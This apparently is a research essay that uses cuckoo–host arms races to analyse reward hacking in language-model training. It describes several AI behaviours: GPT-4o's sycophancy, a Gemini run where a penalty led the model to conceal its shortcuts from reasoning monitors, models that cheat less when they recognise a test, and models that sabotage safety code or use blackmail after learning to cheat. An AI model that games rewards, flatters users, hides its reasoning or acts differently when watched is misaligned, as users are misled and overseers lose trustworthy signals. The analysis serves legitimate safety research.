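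The evidence is better for the parasites than for the hosts. In the usual reading of the fitted model, complexity rose by 0.5% a year in cuckoo finch eggs and about 0.1% a year in prinia eggs, which compounds to about 28% and 5% over 50 years. These percentages come from rounded coefficients and do not appear in the paper. The table uses the annual rates to pair each species' eggs with past and present eggs of the other.

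| Excess complexity of the average prinia egg | Prinia eggs of 1970 | Prinia eggs of 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Cuckoo finch eggs of 1970 | 58% | 66% |
| Cuckoo finch eggs of 2020 | 23% | 29% |

On these estimates, the gap halved, and it would have been only slightly smaller if prinia eggs had not changed at all. The difference between the two rates could be due to chance, so the data fit either a standoff or a slow gain by cuckoo finches. When the researchers recalculated the interval to allow for the greater variation among prinia eggs, it ran from −0.7% to 0.003% a year, barely including zero.

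A trend in egg patterns also isn't enough to identify its cause. Dixit and colleagues considered whether predators or a warming climate could have changed both species' eggs together. They think both are unlikely, since the main predators are snakes that hunt by smell and heat, and hotter conditions should favor fewer markings. The measured trend could also come from the photographs. The researchers calibrated photographs of the older eggs, from a private collection, with one gray card and those of the newer eggs with two different gray standards. A small remaining calibration error could have raised both species' scores, though it would not have changed the gap between them much.

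The older sample is also small, with 82 prinia eggs and 34 cuckoo finch eggs, and complexity fluctuated instead of rising steadily. Prinias may have thrown out some badly matched eggs before anyone could photograph them. This probably had little effect, because prinias often take one to four days to reject an egg and almost any cuckoo finch egg is a poor match for most nests.

### Defenses after the parasite is gone

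When people move a host species to a place without cuckoos, biologists can see which defenses it keeps. The red-billed leiothrix, a small Asian songbird, has lived in Hawaii since 1911. For *Egg color variation, but not egg rejection behavior, changes* (2014), Yang, Liu and colleagues put pure white model eggs into leiothrix nests there and in southern China. The birds rejected all 17 model eggs in Hawaii and all 19 in China, nearly always on the first day. These counts exclude one deserted nest at each site.

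The eggs did differ. In 23 nests from each population, the background color of Hawaiian eggs varied less between nests in two of four measures, and some aspects of color varied more within a clutch. Both changes would make a foreign egg harder to pick out, as one would expect if cuckoo parasitism had been maintaining the birds' egg signatures.

A comparison of two populations cannot rule out other explanations. If only a few birds had founded the Hawaiian population, they might have brought fewer egg colors. Yang and colleagues consider this explanation insufficient, because people released the birds repeatedly up to 1937 and tens of thousands now live on the islands. A small founding group also wouldn't obviously make clutches less uniform. Climate and predators differ between the two sites. The Chinese population is an imperfect control because, although several cuckoo species live nearby,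 no one has reported common cuckoos parasitizing leiothrix in southern China.

The rejection result has a simpler weakness, which is that a pure white egg is so unlike a leiothrix egg that even a fairly lenient bird would probably throw it out. Because the birds at both sites rejected every egg, the test could detect a large loss of the defense but not a modest rise in the rejection threshold.

An older study of village weaverbirds, which Yang and colleagues summarize, shows that the two defenses can change separately and that a change in one can make the other less effective. David Lahti compared African weaverbirds with populations that people had introduced to Mauritius more than 100 years earlier and to Hispaniola more than 200 years earlier. The introduced birds had not significantly lost the ability to recognize foreign eggs. But their own eggs had become less consistent within clutches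 and less distinctive between them, so the same ability worked less well. A reward model that relies on cited sources could lose accuracy in a similar way if good answers stopped citing them, even with no change to the model itself.

Cuckoos became much rarer at Wicken Fen in the decades after 1985, and Thorogood and Davies found that the defenses of the reed warblers there declined too. The parallel decline does not establish whether the warblers changed genetically or each adjusted to the lower risk. Much of the change seems likely to be individual adjustment, like that of warblers that have just seen a cuckoo. A population that can adjust in this way may recover its defenses quickly if cuckoos return.

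A defense can also appear much faster than it fades. After cuckoos began to parasitize azure-winged magpies in Japan, the magpies' rejection rate rose from zero to 30–60% in about 20 years, according to work that Yang and colleagues cite. They consider this too fast for genetic change and suggest that the birds learned from one another. A defense that does almost no harm, as seems true of the blackbirds' defense, may persist for centuries after parasites disappear.

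### When parasites leave

Red-backed shrikes were once frequent cuckoo hosts in Europe. According to Sulej, Charalambidou and Golawski (2025), in *Red-backed Shrikes (Lanius collurio) resist acoustic mimicry by the Common Cuckoo*, cuckoos now parasitize fewer than 1% of nests in most populations. They describe the shrike as a recently abandoned host and say parasitism declined mainly because shrikes became better at recognizing and rejecting foreign eggs.

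Their own experiment tested a different defense. A female cuckoo's call resembles a sparrowhawk's, which makes many small birds hide and so gives her a chance to lay unseen. The researchers played recordings near 62 shrike nests in Poland. Shrikes reacted about equally often to cuckoo and sparrowhawk calls and almost never to dove calls, but they tended to approach the speaker when they heard a cuckoo and to hide when they heard a hawk. On migration in Cyprus, where cuckoos are no threat to them, they reacted far more to hawk calls than to dove calls, while their responses to cuckoo and dove calls did not clearly differ. So shrikes still treat a cuckoo as a danger to the nest, although very few ever lose a brood to one. The experiment can't show that they acquired this skill in the arms race, because it included no related species without a history of parasitism.

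Cuckoos plausibly left shrikes because shrikes became too good at rejecting their eggs, but a low rate of parasitism today doesn't establish this. Cuckoos have also declined in some regions, as at Wicken Fen, and shrike numbers are falling too. Even if egg rejection was the cause, the cuckoos that specialized in shrikes may have died out instead of moving to another host. To tell whether they died out or moved, biologists would have to trace one cuckoo lineage from an old host to a new one.

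The direction of cause can be hard to infer from rejection rates, as in the common redstart. Samaš, Rutila and Grim (2016), in *The common redstart as a suitable model to study cuckoo-host coevolution*, compiled 853 egg experiments from 10 populations and found that redstarts rejected more eggs where parasitism was higher. If strong defenses drive cuckoos away, one might expect less parasitism where rejection is higher. Both effects can occur at different stages, with hosts first rejecting more eggs as parasitism rises and parasites later abandoning the hosts that reject the most, but comparing populations at one time cannot show that sequence.

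Samaš and colleagues also note that people often found the blue eggs of redstart-specialist cuckoos in Central Europe a century ago, but they know of no recent reports. The specialists may have disappeared from the region or moved to another host, or people may have stopped looking. Long studies of living birds help, but even 11 seasons in Finland were hardly enough to establish a trend in parasitism, because the share of parasitized nests varied between 17% and 50% from year to year.

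These populations suggest three ways an arms race can go. Prinias and cuckoo finches are apparently still escalating, leiothrix have kept a defense but have no parasite to use it against, and cuckoos have largely stopped parasitizing shrikes. The shrike outcome is the easiest to misread, because someone who counted only shrike nests would conclude that cuckoos had been defeated, even if they were doing well in the nests of other birds. Similarly, when a developer sees less flattery after retraining a reward model, the policy may have moved to an exploit that nobody is counting.

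### The GPT-4o rollback

The most detailed public account of such a failure in a commercial model is OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI finished the rollout on a Friday and recognized the problem by Sunday. It changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users, according to the company's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

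OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, which cover things like correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, and also changed the model's memory of past conversations and its training data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes the user ratings probably increased sycophancy further, because they sometimes favor agreeable answers.

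A small calculation shows how harmless changes can add up to a harmful one. Suppose that the primary signal scores a flattering answer one point below a plain one, and that user ratings score it two points above. If user ratings have a share $w$ of the total weight, the flattering answer's advantage is

$$2w - (1 - w) = 3w - 1$$

Flattery comes out ahead when $w$ exceeds one third. If two changes each raise $w$ by 0.2 from zero, either alone leaves flattery 0.4 points behind, but both together put it 0.2 points ahead. With $\beta = 0.1$, the best policy's odds of flattering are about 7 times the reference model's after both changes, but only about a fiftieth of the reference model's after either change alone. These numbers are invented because OpenAI has not published its weights.

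The checks before release missed the problem for different reasons. OpenAI's standard test sets generally gave good results, but none of the tests it used to approve a release measured sycophancy. The company also compared how a small number of users reacted to the new model with reactions to the old one, and the users seemed to like the new model. But this comparison relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of evidence as the new reward signal. If users reward flattery, both the training and the test will favor it, much as ensemble members that share an error will agree on a bad answer.

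Some expert testers said that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, although none of the hands-on testing was aimed at sycophancy. OpenAI released the update anyway because users had liked it, and later called this the wrong decision. In hindsight, the testers were the most informative check, perhaps because their judgment depended least on user approval, but we can't tell from one case how far to trust them. If testers have similar doubts about most updates, including good ones, acting on every doubt would produce many rejection errors. OpenAI has not reported how often testers raise such doubts.

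The account also doesn't establish what caused the sycophancy. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and said only that each change may have played a part. Finding the cause would require retraining the model without the user ratings, then without each of the other changes, and comparing the results. OpenAI has published no such comparison.

The episode is limited evidence of an arms race because it covers only one move by each side. The policy learned to give answers that users rewarded too generously, and OpenAI withdrew it. OpenAI also promised to test for sycophancy before future releases, to let problems with a model's behavior block a launch, and to try some updates on volunteers first. These measures resemble a host's new defenses more than the rollback does. There would be escalation if later models got around them, but OpenAI's account ends too early to show whether any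 did.

### A penalty on written reasoning

Google has published figures from an accident that shows what can happen when a penalty targets the visible sign of an exploit. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of cheating. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts was mistakenly applied to this reasoning. A shortcut is a way to earn the reward without doing the task as intended.

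Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details, and Cheng (2026) quotes the main passage in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. During the run, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while solution features associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

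The 61% measures vocabulary, not the number of shortcuts the model admitted to. Suppose shortcuts increased by 26%, in line with the features of the solutions. For every 100 shortcuts at the start, there would be 126 at the end. The model would have mentioned about 89 of the first 100 and about 80 of the later 126. Mentioned shortcuts would have fallen by only about a tenth, while unmentioned ones would have risen from about 11 to 46. Someone who monitored only the vocabulary would have seen a large improvement while cheating became more common and harder to notice.

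A small difference in reward can produce such a shift. The odds that a shortcut went unmentioned rose from about 0.13 to 0.57, or 4.5 times. For the exact optimal policy, a reward difference of $\beta \ln 4.5$ would be enough, which is 0.15 points when $\beta = 0.1$. This is only a rough guide to scale, because the actual run may not have reached that optimum and Google's value of $\beta$ is not public.

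Selection for concealment works the same way wherever detection depends on a sign that can vary separately from the harm. A host that rejects badly matched eggs makes such eggs rarer, but the surviving cuckoo chicks are no less destructive. The penalty likewise made admissions of shortcuts rarer without making shortcuts less rewarding. Model outputs that took a shortcut without discussing it scored better, so training made them more common.

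An observer who wants to detect concealment needs a sign that the host or the penalty does not act on. Dixit and colleagues used the fine scribbles on prinia eggs, which let them identify parasite eggs however well these matched in other ways. Prinias seem to ignore the scribbles, so cuckoo finches may have been under no pressure to evolve them. Google's researchers could similarly look for shortcuts in the solutions themselves. If a developer penalized those features too, they might also become less reliable signs of concealment.

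Google has stronger evidence of cause than a before-and-after comparison. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer took the reasoning into account, the model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This suggests that the penalty caused the decline, though the two runs may have differed in other ways. The run was also small and not part of any production model, so it shows what this kind of pressure can do in a major developer's training system, but not how often this happens in models that people use.

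### What outsiders can't check

Demonstrating an arms race in production training would require a dated series of policies and reward models from the same developer. Researchers could then test each policy against earlier and later reward models, as in the table of egg complexity. If there is an arms race, a new policy should exploit the old reward model more easily than the current one, and the current reward model should catch old exploits that its predecessor missed. If developers are only fixing unrelated faults, the results should show no such pattern.

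Developers rarely publish what this would take, which includes their reward models, the weights of different reward signals, the preference data for each round and the list of exploits they found and fixed. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card*, for instance, mentions human preference data and "novel reinforcement learning techniques" but gives little detail about either. Fortune reported that Meta's equivalent document for Llama 4 drew criticism for being similarly thin, and that OpenAI decided not to release a technical safety report for GPT-4.1 because it did not consider it a frontier model.

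Publicly known failures are not a random sample. Users noticed the sycophancy of GPT-4o, and Google chose to describe its accident. Exploits that developers caught before release, or that nobody has caught, may never appear in any public record. A rise in reported incidents could therefore mean more exploitation, better detection or more openness, and outsiders have no good way to tell these apart.

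Tests of released models avoid some of this selection, but a model can behave differently when it recognizes a test. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, December 2026) covers a report that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. In quick and admittedly tentative experiments, peralice (*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, 2026) found that Anthropic's Fable 5.2 cheated much less when one added line said that the task was part of a benchmark. The same line made little difference to the previous version. A falling rate of cheating across versions could therefore combine real improvement from better training with better recognition of tests.

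Even a complete series of models would show only that a trait had become more or less common, not which part of training caused the change. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) presents a method for measuring the separate training pressures that make a trait more common. It would help with cases like GPT-4o, where several changes were introduced together, but it needs data from inside the training process.

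Open models allow some independent checks. The developers of Olmo 3 published versions from before and after a stage of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) used them to test whether this stage makes a model prioritize satisfying whatever grades it over doing the intended task, an effect that Apollo Research and OpenAI had reported in another model. The effect did not appear in Olmo 3. An outsider could run this test only because both versions were available, and a similar test of preference training would also need the reward model from each round.

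## When accepting some exploitation costs less than preventing it

Hosts and developers sometimes notice an exploit and leave it alone. This can be a mistake, but it can also do less harm than preventing the exploit, because every defense has drawbacks.

### Birds that recognize an egg and keep it

Ruiz-Raya, Soler and colleagues (2015), in *Could a Factor That Does Not Affect Egg Recognition Influence the Decision*, studied egg recognition separately from rejection in blackbirds in southern Spain. They emptied abandoned blackbird eggs, refilled them with sand and silicone, and painted them red. The eggs were the same size and color but weighed about 3, 6.7 (the normal weight) or 10 grams. On their first visit, females pecked the red eggs about three times on average, whatever the weight, compared with 0.4 times for natural eggs in other nests. The birds apparently recognized all three kinds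 equally well.

Within two hours, the blackbirds had ejected about a third of the light and normal eggs but none of the heavy ones. After five days, they had ejected only 21.4% of the heavy eggs, a significantly lower share than for the others. Ruiz-Raya and colleagues suggest that a heavy egg is riskier to lift because a bird might break its own eggs in the process. The films show no failed attempts, so the birds do not seem to have tried and given up. No bird broke an egg, so the risk is an inference. Because cuckoos don't parasitize these blackbirds, even a small risk could outweigh the benefit of ejecting an egg.

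For *Egg‐Inspection Frequency Predicts Egg Recognition but Not Ejection in a Cuckoo Host* (2026), Zheng, Zhang and colleagues put model cuckoo eggs into 96 Daurian redstart nests in northeastern China. Females then inspected the clutch for 24 seconds an hour, up from 13. Females that inspected more were more likely to peck the foreign egg, which the researchers took as a sign of recognition, but were no more likely to eject it.

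This is weak evidence that inspection has no effect on ejection, because only 9 of the 89 females with a known outcome kept the egg. Pecking is also an incomplete measure of recognition, since 80 females ejected the egg but only 70 were filmed pecking it, which leaves at least 10 that ejected it without recorded pecking. Earlier work on redstarts, which Zheng and colleagues cite, is more convincing. All the birds that recognized the foreign egg ejected it when the risk of parasitism was high, but half kept it when there was no risk.

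A developer can be in the same position as those redstarts. A developer who knows that a reward model overrates headings still has to decide whether to correct it, and a better detector won't reduce exploitation if nobody acts on what it finds.

### Acceptance, tolerance and resistance

Acceptance means only that the host keeps the egg. *An experimental test of host's life history traits modulation* distinguishes resistance, a defense that makes successful parasitism less likely, from tolerance, which reduces the damage after parasitism has happened without necessarily harming the parasite. A tolerant host might, for example, lay more eggs so that some of its own chicks survive alongside the parasite's. That wouldn't help a reed warbler, because the cuckoo chick pushes out the whole brood. A blackbird that keeps a heavy egg has accepted it, but is tolerant only if it also loses less by keeping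 it.

As *Behavioral Immunity in Insects* explains, resistance makes parasites rarer, which eventually makes resistance less worth the burden it places on the host. By contrast, tolerance lets parasites spread, which makes tolerance more valuable. Similarly, having doctors review medical answers reduces the harm from flattery but does not stop training from rewarding it. Further training can then make flattery more common and give the doctors more to catch.

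Hosts may also accept eggs because parasites punish rejection. In 2007, Hoover and Robinson reported an experiment on prothonotary warblers, which raise cowbird chicks. When they removed the cowbird egg and let cowbirds reach the nest, 56% of the nests were raided, compared with 6% when they left the egg in place. They recorded no raids where they kept cowbirds out. This is good evidence that cowbirds raid nests that have lost a cowbird egg. It is less clear that they do so to punish rejection, because they also raided 20% of nests that had never held a cowbird egg, and a raided host often nests again, which gives the cowbird another chance to lay. The warblers also hadn't rejected any eggs themselves, so the experiment shows that rejection could lead to a raid, but not that warblers accept eggs for this reason.

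### The condition for leaving an exploit alone

For a reward model, the comparison is between the loss that a defense would prevent and what the defense costs. Suppose a policy gives $N$ answers, a share $q$ of them exploit the reward model, and each of these causes an average loss of $L$. A defense prevents a share $h$ of the exploits but wrongly penalizes a share $e$ of the good answers, at a cost of $C_r$ each. It also requires labels and other work costing $F$, and reduces the policy's capabilities by an amount worth $K$. Leaving the exploit alone is cheaper when

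$$h\,q\,N L \;<\; e\,(1-q)\,N C_r + F + K$$

Suppose a model gives a million answers a month and 2% of them flatter the user, each causing an average loss of 10 cents. A defense that stops 80% of the flattery saves $1,600. If it wrongly penalizes 1% of the good answers at 5 cents each, that costs $490. Adding $1,000 for labels and $500 in lost capability brings the total to $1,990, which is more than the defense saves, so the developer should accept the flattery. The defense becomes worthwhile when about 2.5% of answers flatter, or at the original 2% if each case does a dollar's worth of harm. These amounts are invented, and in practice $L$ and $K$ are hard to estimate.

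The fixed cost $F$ can be large in production. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on a language model, describes coding agents that found published bug fixes instead of working out their own. The developers responded with new training examples, changes to the training environments, adversarial screening and audits throughout training. A defense can also make the remaining exploits harder to see, which should count against it. This happened in the training run that Google described in October 2026, where a penalty for shortcuts was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning.

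The condition is easy to apply when $q$ and $L$ are fixed, but policy optimization tends to raise $q$ and may find exploits with a larger $L$. A developer who tolerates an exploit needs reason to think the loss will stay small as training continues.

### Why no useful proxy is completely safe

The best reason to accept some exploitation would be a guarantee that raising the reward model's score never lowers true quality. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy reward with this guarantee unhackable. A proxy is hackable if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order from the true reward.

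In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point to the owner. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms, even though the owner values the two rooms more. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is unhackable as long as the robot either definitely cleans or definitely doesn't clean each room.

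That changes if the robot can act at random. Cleaning only the attic scores 1 on the second proxy and has a true value of 1. Always cleaning the kitchen and cleaning the attic 90% of the time scores 0.9 but has a true value of 1.9, so the proxy ranks the worse policy higher.

Skalse and colleagues prove that, among all policies that can randomize, an unhackable proxy must either rank every policy exactly as the true reward does or give them all the same value. The argument is short if a policy can choose at random between two complete plans. Suppose the proxy and the true reward never rank two policies in opposite orders, and take the best and worst policies under both. Any other policy has the same true reward as some mixture of these two, and the same proxy reward as a possibly different mixture. If the two mixtures differed, a mixture halfway between them would score higher than the policy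 on one measure and lower on the other. So the mixtures must be the same, and the two measures rank all policies identically.

The theorem still holds when policies are restricted to those that are nearly optimal under the proxy, or nearly deterministic. It doesn't hold for a finite set of policies, where some useful unhackable proxy always exists, though a given reward model may not be one. Language models sample their words, so the theorem applies to policy optimization.

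The theorem still leaves room for tolerating some exploitation, because it concerns whether any loss is possible, not how large the loss is. A proxy that misranks two policies by a thousandth of a point counts as hackable. So does one that merely undervalues a good policy that training would never find. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict" and note that a hackable proxy won't necessarily be hacked. A developer can't guarantee zero loss but might still be able to bound the loss.

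### Heavy-tailed errors and the KL penalty

The usual way to limit the loss from exploitation is a KL penalty. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that the protection this gives depends on how quickly the reward model's errors become rarer as they get larger. The paper writes the score as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is true quality and $X$ is the error. The error is heavy-tailed if the chance that $X$ exceeds $x$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential as $x$ grows.

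Suppose the reference policy makes an error larger than $t$ with probability $\varepsilon_0$, and a new policy raises this probability to $\varepsilon$ without changing anything else. The KL divergence is

$$\varepsilon \ln\frac{\varepsilon}{\varepsilon_0} + (1-\varepsilon)\ln\frac{1-\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon_0}$$

The table, calculated here from this formula, compares one heavy-tailed and one light-tailed error.

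| Chance of an error above $t$ under the reference | $t$ | New share of answers above $t$ | Gain in average score | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1/t^3$ (heavy) | 1,000 | 1% | 15 | 0.15 |
| $1/t^3$ (heavy) | 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 15 | 0.0003 |
| $e^{-t}$ (light) | 1,000 | 1% | 10 | 9.9 |
| $e^{-t}$ (light) | 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 10 | 10 |

If the reward distribution has a heavy tail, the policy can gain any amount of reward with almost no KL divergence by giving rarer and more extreme answers. The KL penalty still limits the gain when the tail is light.

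The result isn't necessarily catastrophic, despite the paper's title, because nearly all of the policy's answers are the same as before. Average true quality stays close to the reference's unless the rare answers are extremely harmful. The developer has still wasted the training. The theorem shows only that such policies exist, and Kwa and colleagues think ordinary training with a KL penalty is more likely to produce other policies.

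They also tested two small reward models, whose scores looked mostly light-tailed. They searched for word sequences that would get extreme scores from one of the models. Using the best of these in 1% of answers would have produced a KL divergence of about 13 and a gain of less than 0.03. A stronger search might find worse cases.

If errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, weakening the KL penalty raises true quality without limit. Gao and colleagues saw quality peak and then fall, which this result can't explain. Kwa and colleagues suspect that errors depend on quality, and they give an example in which the score is right on average at every level of quality. In the example, quality follows a standard normal distribution, and the reward model makes errors only on answers within one standard deviation of average. Very high scores then come almost entirely from these mediocre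 answers, so average quality stops rising as the penalty weakens. The paper puts the limit of average quality at 0, but it appears to be 1, because the better of these answers need a slightly smaller error to reach a given score.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, also find that the tail determines whether pushing a measure too far is merely useless or actually harmful. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, then dropped the assumption of independence. If quality and error are jointly normal, with variances $a$ and $b$ and covariance $c$, each extra point of score brings on average

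$$\frac{a+c}{a+b+2c}$$

points of quality when scores are high. This is positive whenever the score and quality are positively correlated to begin with, so a sensible proxy stays useful in this case.

In the second, less reassuring example, the error is heavy-tailed and tends to be largest when quality is lowest, and average quality falls toward its minimum as the score rises. It falls faster when the tail is lighter. Doubling the required score cuts average quality to a quarter in one version and to a sixteenth in a lighter-tailed one. A developer therefore needs to know both how common large errors are and which answers they fall on.

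### What a correlation can guarantee

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) consider Skalse and colleagues' definition too restrictive. In *Correlated Proxies*, they require only that the proxy and true reward have a positive correlation, $r$, on the behavior of a base policy, which a developer might be able to measure. They define reward hacking as optimizing the proxy in a way that leaves true reward below the base policy's. In a traffic simulation, average speed is a reasonable proxy for short commutes when people drive normally. But cars trained to maximize it blocked the on-ramps, so highway traffic moved freely while other drivers waited indefinitely.

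Let $G_{\text{true}}$ and $G_{\text{proxy}}$ be the new policy's gains over the base policy, in standard deviations of each reward under the base policy. The bound is

$$G_{\text{true}} \ge \frac{1}{r}\Big(G_{\text{proxy}} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\Big), \qquad \chi^2 = \sum_y \frac{\pi(y)^2}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y)} - 1$$

Like KL, the chi-squared divergence, $\chi^2$, measures drift, but it grows much faster when a policy favors answers that were very rare. In the first row of the table above, KL is 0.15, but $\chi^2$ is about 100,000.

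The guarantee weakens as optimization increases. For best-of-$n$ selection, $\chi^2$ is $(n-1)^2/(2n-1)$. If scores are normally distributed, the bound guarantees an improvement only when the correlation $r$ is at least 0.42 at $n = 4$, 0.76 at $n = 16$, and 0.91 at $n = 64$. These thresholds are this report's own calculations. Below them the policy may still improve, but the bound doesn't guarantee it.

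Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, replied with a method that trains the policy against the worst true reward compatible with the correlation. Their bound is

$$G_{\text{true}} \ge r\,G_{\text{proxy}} - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - G_{\text{proxy}}^2}$$

With $r = 0.8$, $\chi^2 = 1$ and a proxy gain of 0.9, the new bound guarantees a true gain of 0.46, compared with 0.38 from the original. But the two bounds become positive at the same point, so the new one doesn't let a developer optimize any further while still guaranteeing a positive true gain.

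Both bounds also require that the base policy has some chance of doing anything the new policy does. The correlation provides no information about behavior the base policy never produces, so the true reward for that behavior could be arbitrarily bad. The developer also has to estimate $r$ from a sample, which probably won't include an exploit that appears in one answer in a million.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested penalties in five settings, including RLHF with a large reward model standing in for true quality. In the RLHF setting, the base policy scored 16.37, and training with no penalty lowered its score to 9.16. The best KL penalty gave 16.81 and the best chi-squared penalty 16.94, a difference smaller than the variation between KL runs. They chose the best strength for each penalty using the true reward, which a developer usually can't do.

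### When learned hacking spreads

These bounds cover only the behavior that the true reward measures. The strongest argument against tolerating exploitation is that a model that learns to exploit its reward on one task may start to misbehave on others.

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it in production coding environments where cheating was possible. After the model learned to cheat, it cooperated with malicious users, reasoned about harmful goals and pretended to share its developers' aims. When asked to work on code for safety research, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

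Such spreading can easily reverse the earlier calculation. If tolerating flattery led to serious misconduct in one answer in 10,000, at $100 a case, the monthly loss would rise by $10,000, five times the cost of the defense.

The most relevant mitigation is inoculation prompting, which means telling the model during training that cheating is acceptable in this setting. In Anthropic's study, it reduced the wider misconduct by 75–90%, although the model still cheated more than 99% of the time. In biological terms, this is tolerance, because it limits the harm but leaves the exploit in place. It can also make models learn hacks faster (Jose and Stastny, 2026, *Shallow Beliefs*), much as tolerance lets parasites spread. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* notes that preventing the cheating and making safety training more diverse also worked.

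Jose and Stastny reproduced the main result with a 70-billion-parameter model and 103 programming problems whose tests were deliberately wrong. Models that learned to cheat became more willing to frame a colleague or to use blackmail to stop a monitoring system. Models that learned to cheat with inoculation prompts scored about the same on misconduct as models that had never learned to cheat. They also tried to instill the same idea beforehand by training on 56,000 synthetic documents that presented cheating as compatible with good behavior. The model then spoke approvingly of cheating, but after learning to cheat it behaved worse than models that had not seen the documents.

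Other results are weaker. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, found that reward hacking led to some wider misalignment, but Jose and Stastny report that they found no measurable benefit from inoculation. An earlier OpenAI paper, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), found that reward hacking caused some misconduct but none on its main measure. In most of this work the exploit is cheating on programming tests. A model might treat cheating as a clear breach of the rules but not treat long or flattering answers that way, so the findings may not apply to the more common faults of preference reward models.

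Inoculation also has mixed effects on cheating itself. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two small models cheated almost every time during training, but almost never after the researchers removed the inoculation prompt. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), cheating rates after inoculation still ranged from 23% to 45% across four test prompts. Ordinary training led to a rate of 49.8% when the test prompt matched the training prompt.

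More worryingly, mitigations may hide misconduct. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture containing 20% insecure code. It gave harmful answers to fewer than 0.4% of standard test questions, but to 22.3% when the prompt asked for a format resembling the code. After inoculation, prompts that resembled the inoculation prompt could trigger misconduct, even if they meant the opposite. These were fine-tuning experiments, and the effect was smaller when the training examples came from the model itself, as they do in reinforcement learning. Still, the question matters for models that people use, because Anthropic has used inoculation in training Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, according to *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026).

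### Which exploits to leave alone

Whether to tolerate an exploit depends mainly on the stakes, whether the damage is reversible, how bad the rare, worst errors could be, how easily developers can detect the exploit, and whether it generalizes. The counseling replies that began with the same word in the experiments by Baldo and colleagues are easy to tolerate, because each one does almost no harm, the harm can't get much worse however common the habit becomes, and a simple script can count them. Nobody has given a reason to expect the habit to generalize.

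Flattery is harder to judge because the stakes vary between questions. A developer might reasonably tolerate it in comments on a poem but not in answers about medication. This approach works only if the system can distinguish the two cases and if training on the poems doesn't make the medical answers more flattering.

Withdrawing a model doesn't always undo an exploit. OpenAI restored the old version of GPT-4o in about a day, which limited the loss from that episode. But the goblin habit reached later OpenAI models through their training data, and withdrawing a model doesn't remove its answers from data that developers have already collected. *Countdown-Code* found that when just 1% of the fine-tuning examples contained cheating, models learned to cheat and reinforcement learning then amplified the cheating. A developer who tolerates an exploit should therefore at least keep answers that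 use it out of the next model's training data.

Most of these criteria weigh against tolerating cheating on tests. It can lead to other misconduct, penalties can make it harder to detect, and a single piece of bad code can do a great deal of damage. The average loss so far is therefore a poor guide to the total, because a few cases that haven't happened yet could account for most of it.

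## Where the biological comparison fails

The comparison between cuckoos and policies fails in at least seven ways. Each undermines a different lesson from the birds, although a closer biological match can sometimes support part of that lesson.

### Good and bad answers from one policy

A warbler that removes a cuckoo egg without damaging its own eggs loses no offspring, because another bird laid the egg it removed. But a policy's good answers and its exploits come from the same parameters, so training against an exploit can also make good answers less likely, even if the defense never misclassifies an answer.

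Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, treat correct answers, exploits and rejected answers as three populations inside one policy. Their verifier gives a reward of 1 to correct answers and exploits, and 0 to everything else. Let $p_G$ be the share of correct answers and $p_H$ the share of exploits. In the simplest case, worked out here from their equations, the policy has one separate parameter for each population. Training by gradient ascent then changes the ratio of exploits to correct answers at the rate

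$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{p_H}{p_G} = (1 - p_G - p_H)(p_H - p_G)$$

Whenever exploits are more common than correct answers, their share of accepted answers grows, although both earn the same reward. In real policies, however, the changes that make correct answers more likely than rejected ones may favor exploits even more, in which case exploits can gain share even when they start as the minority. In one simulation, exploits began as 30% of accepted answers and their share grew. Correct answers as a share of all answers rose at first and then fell.

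In another simulation, pushing down known exploits initially also reduced correct answers. Moya and colleagues avoided this by removing the part of the correction that would have changed the overall acceptance rate. If the verifier accepts every correct answer, as they assume, any share that this correction takes from exploits goes to correct answers.

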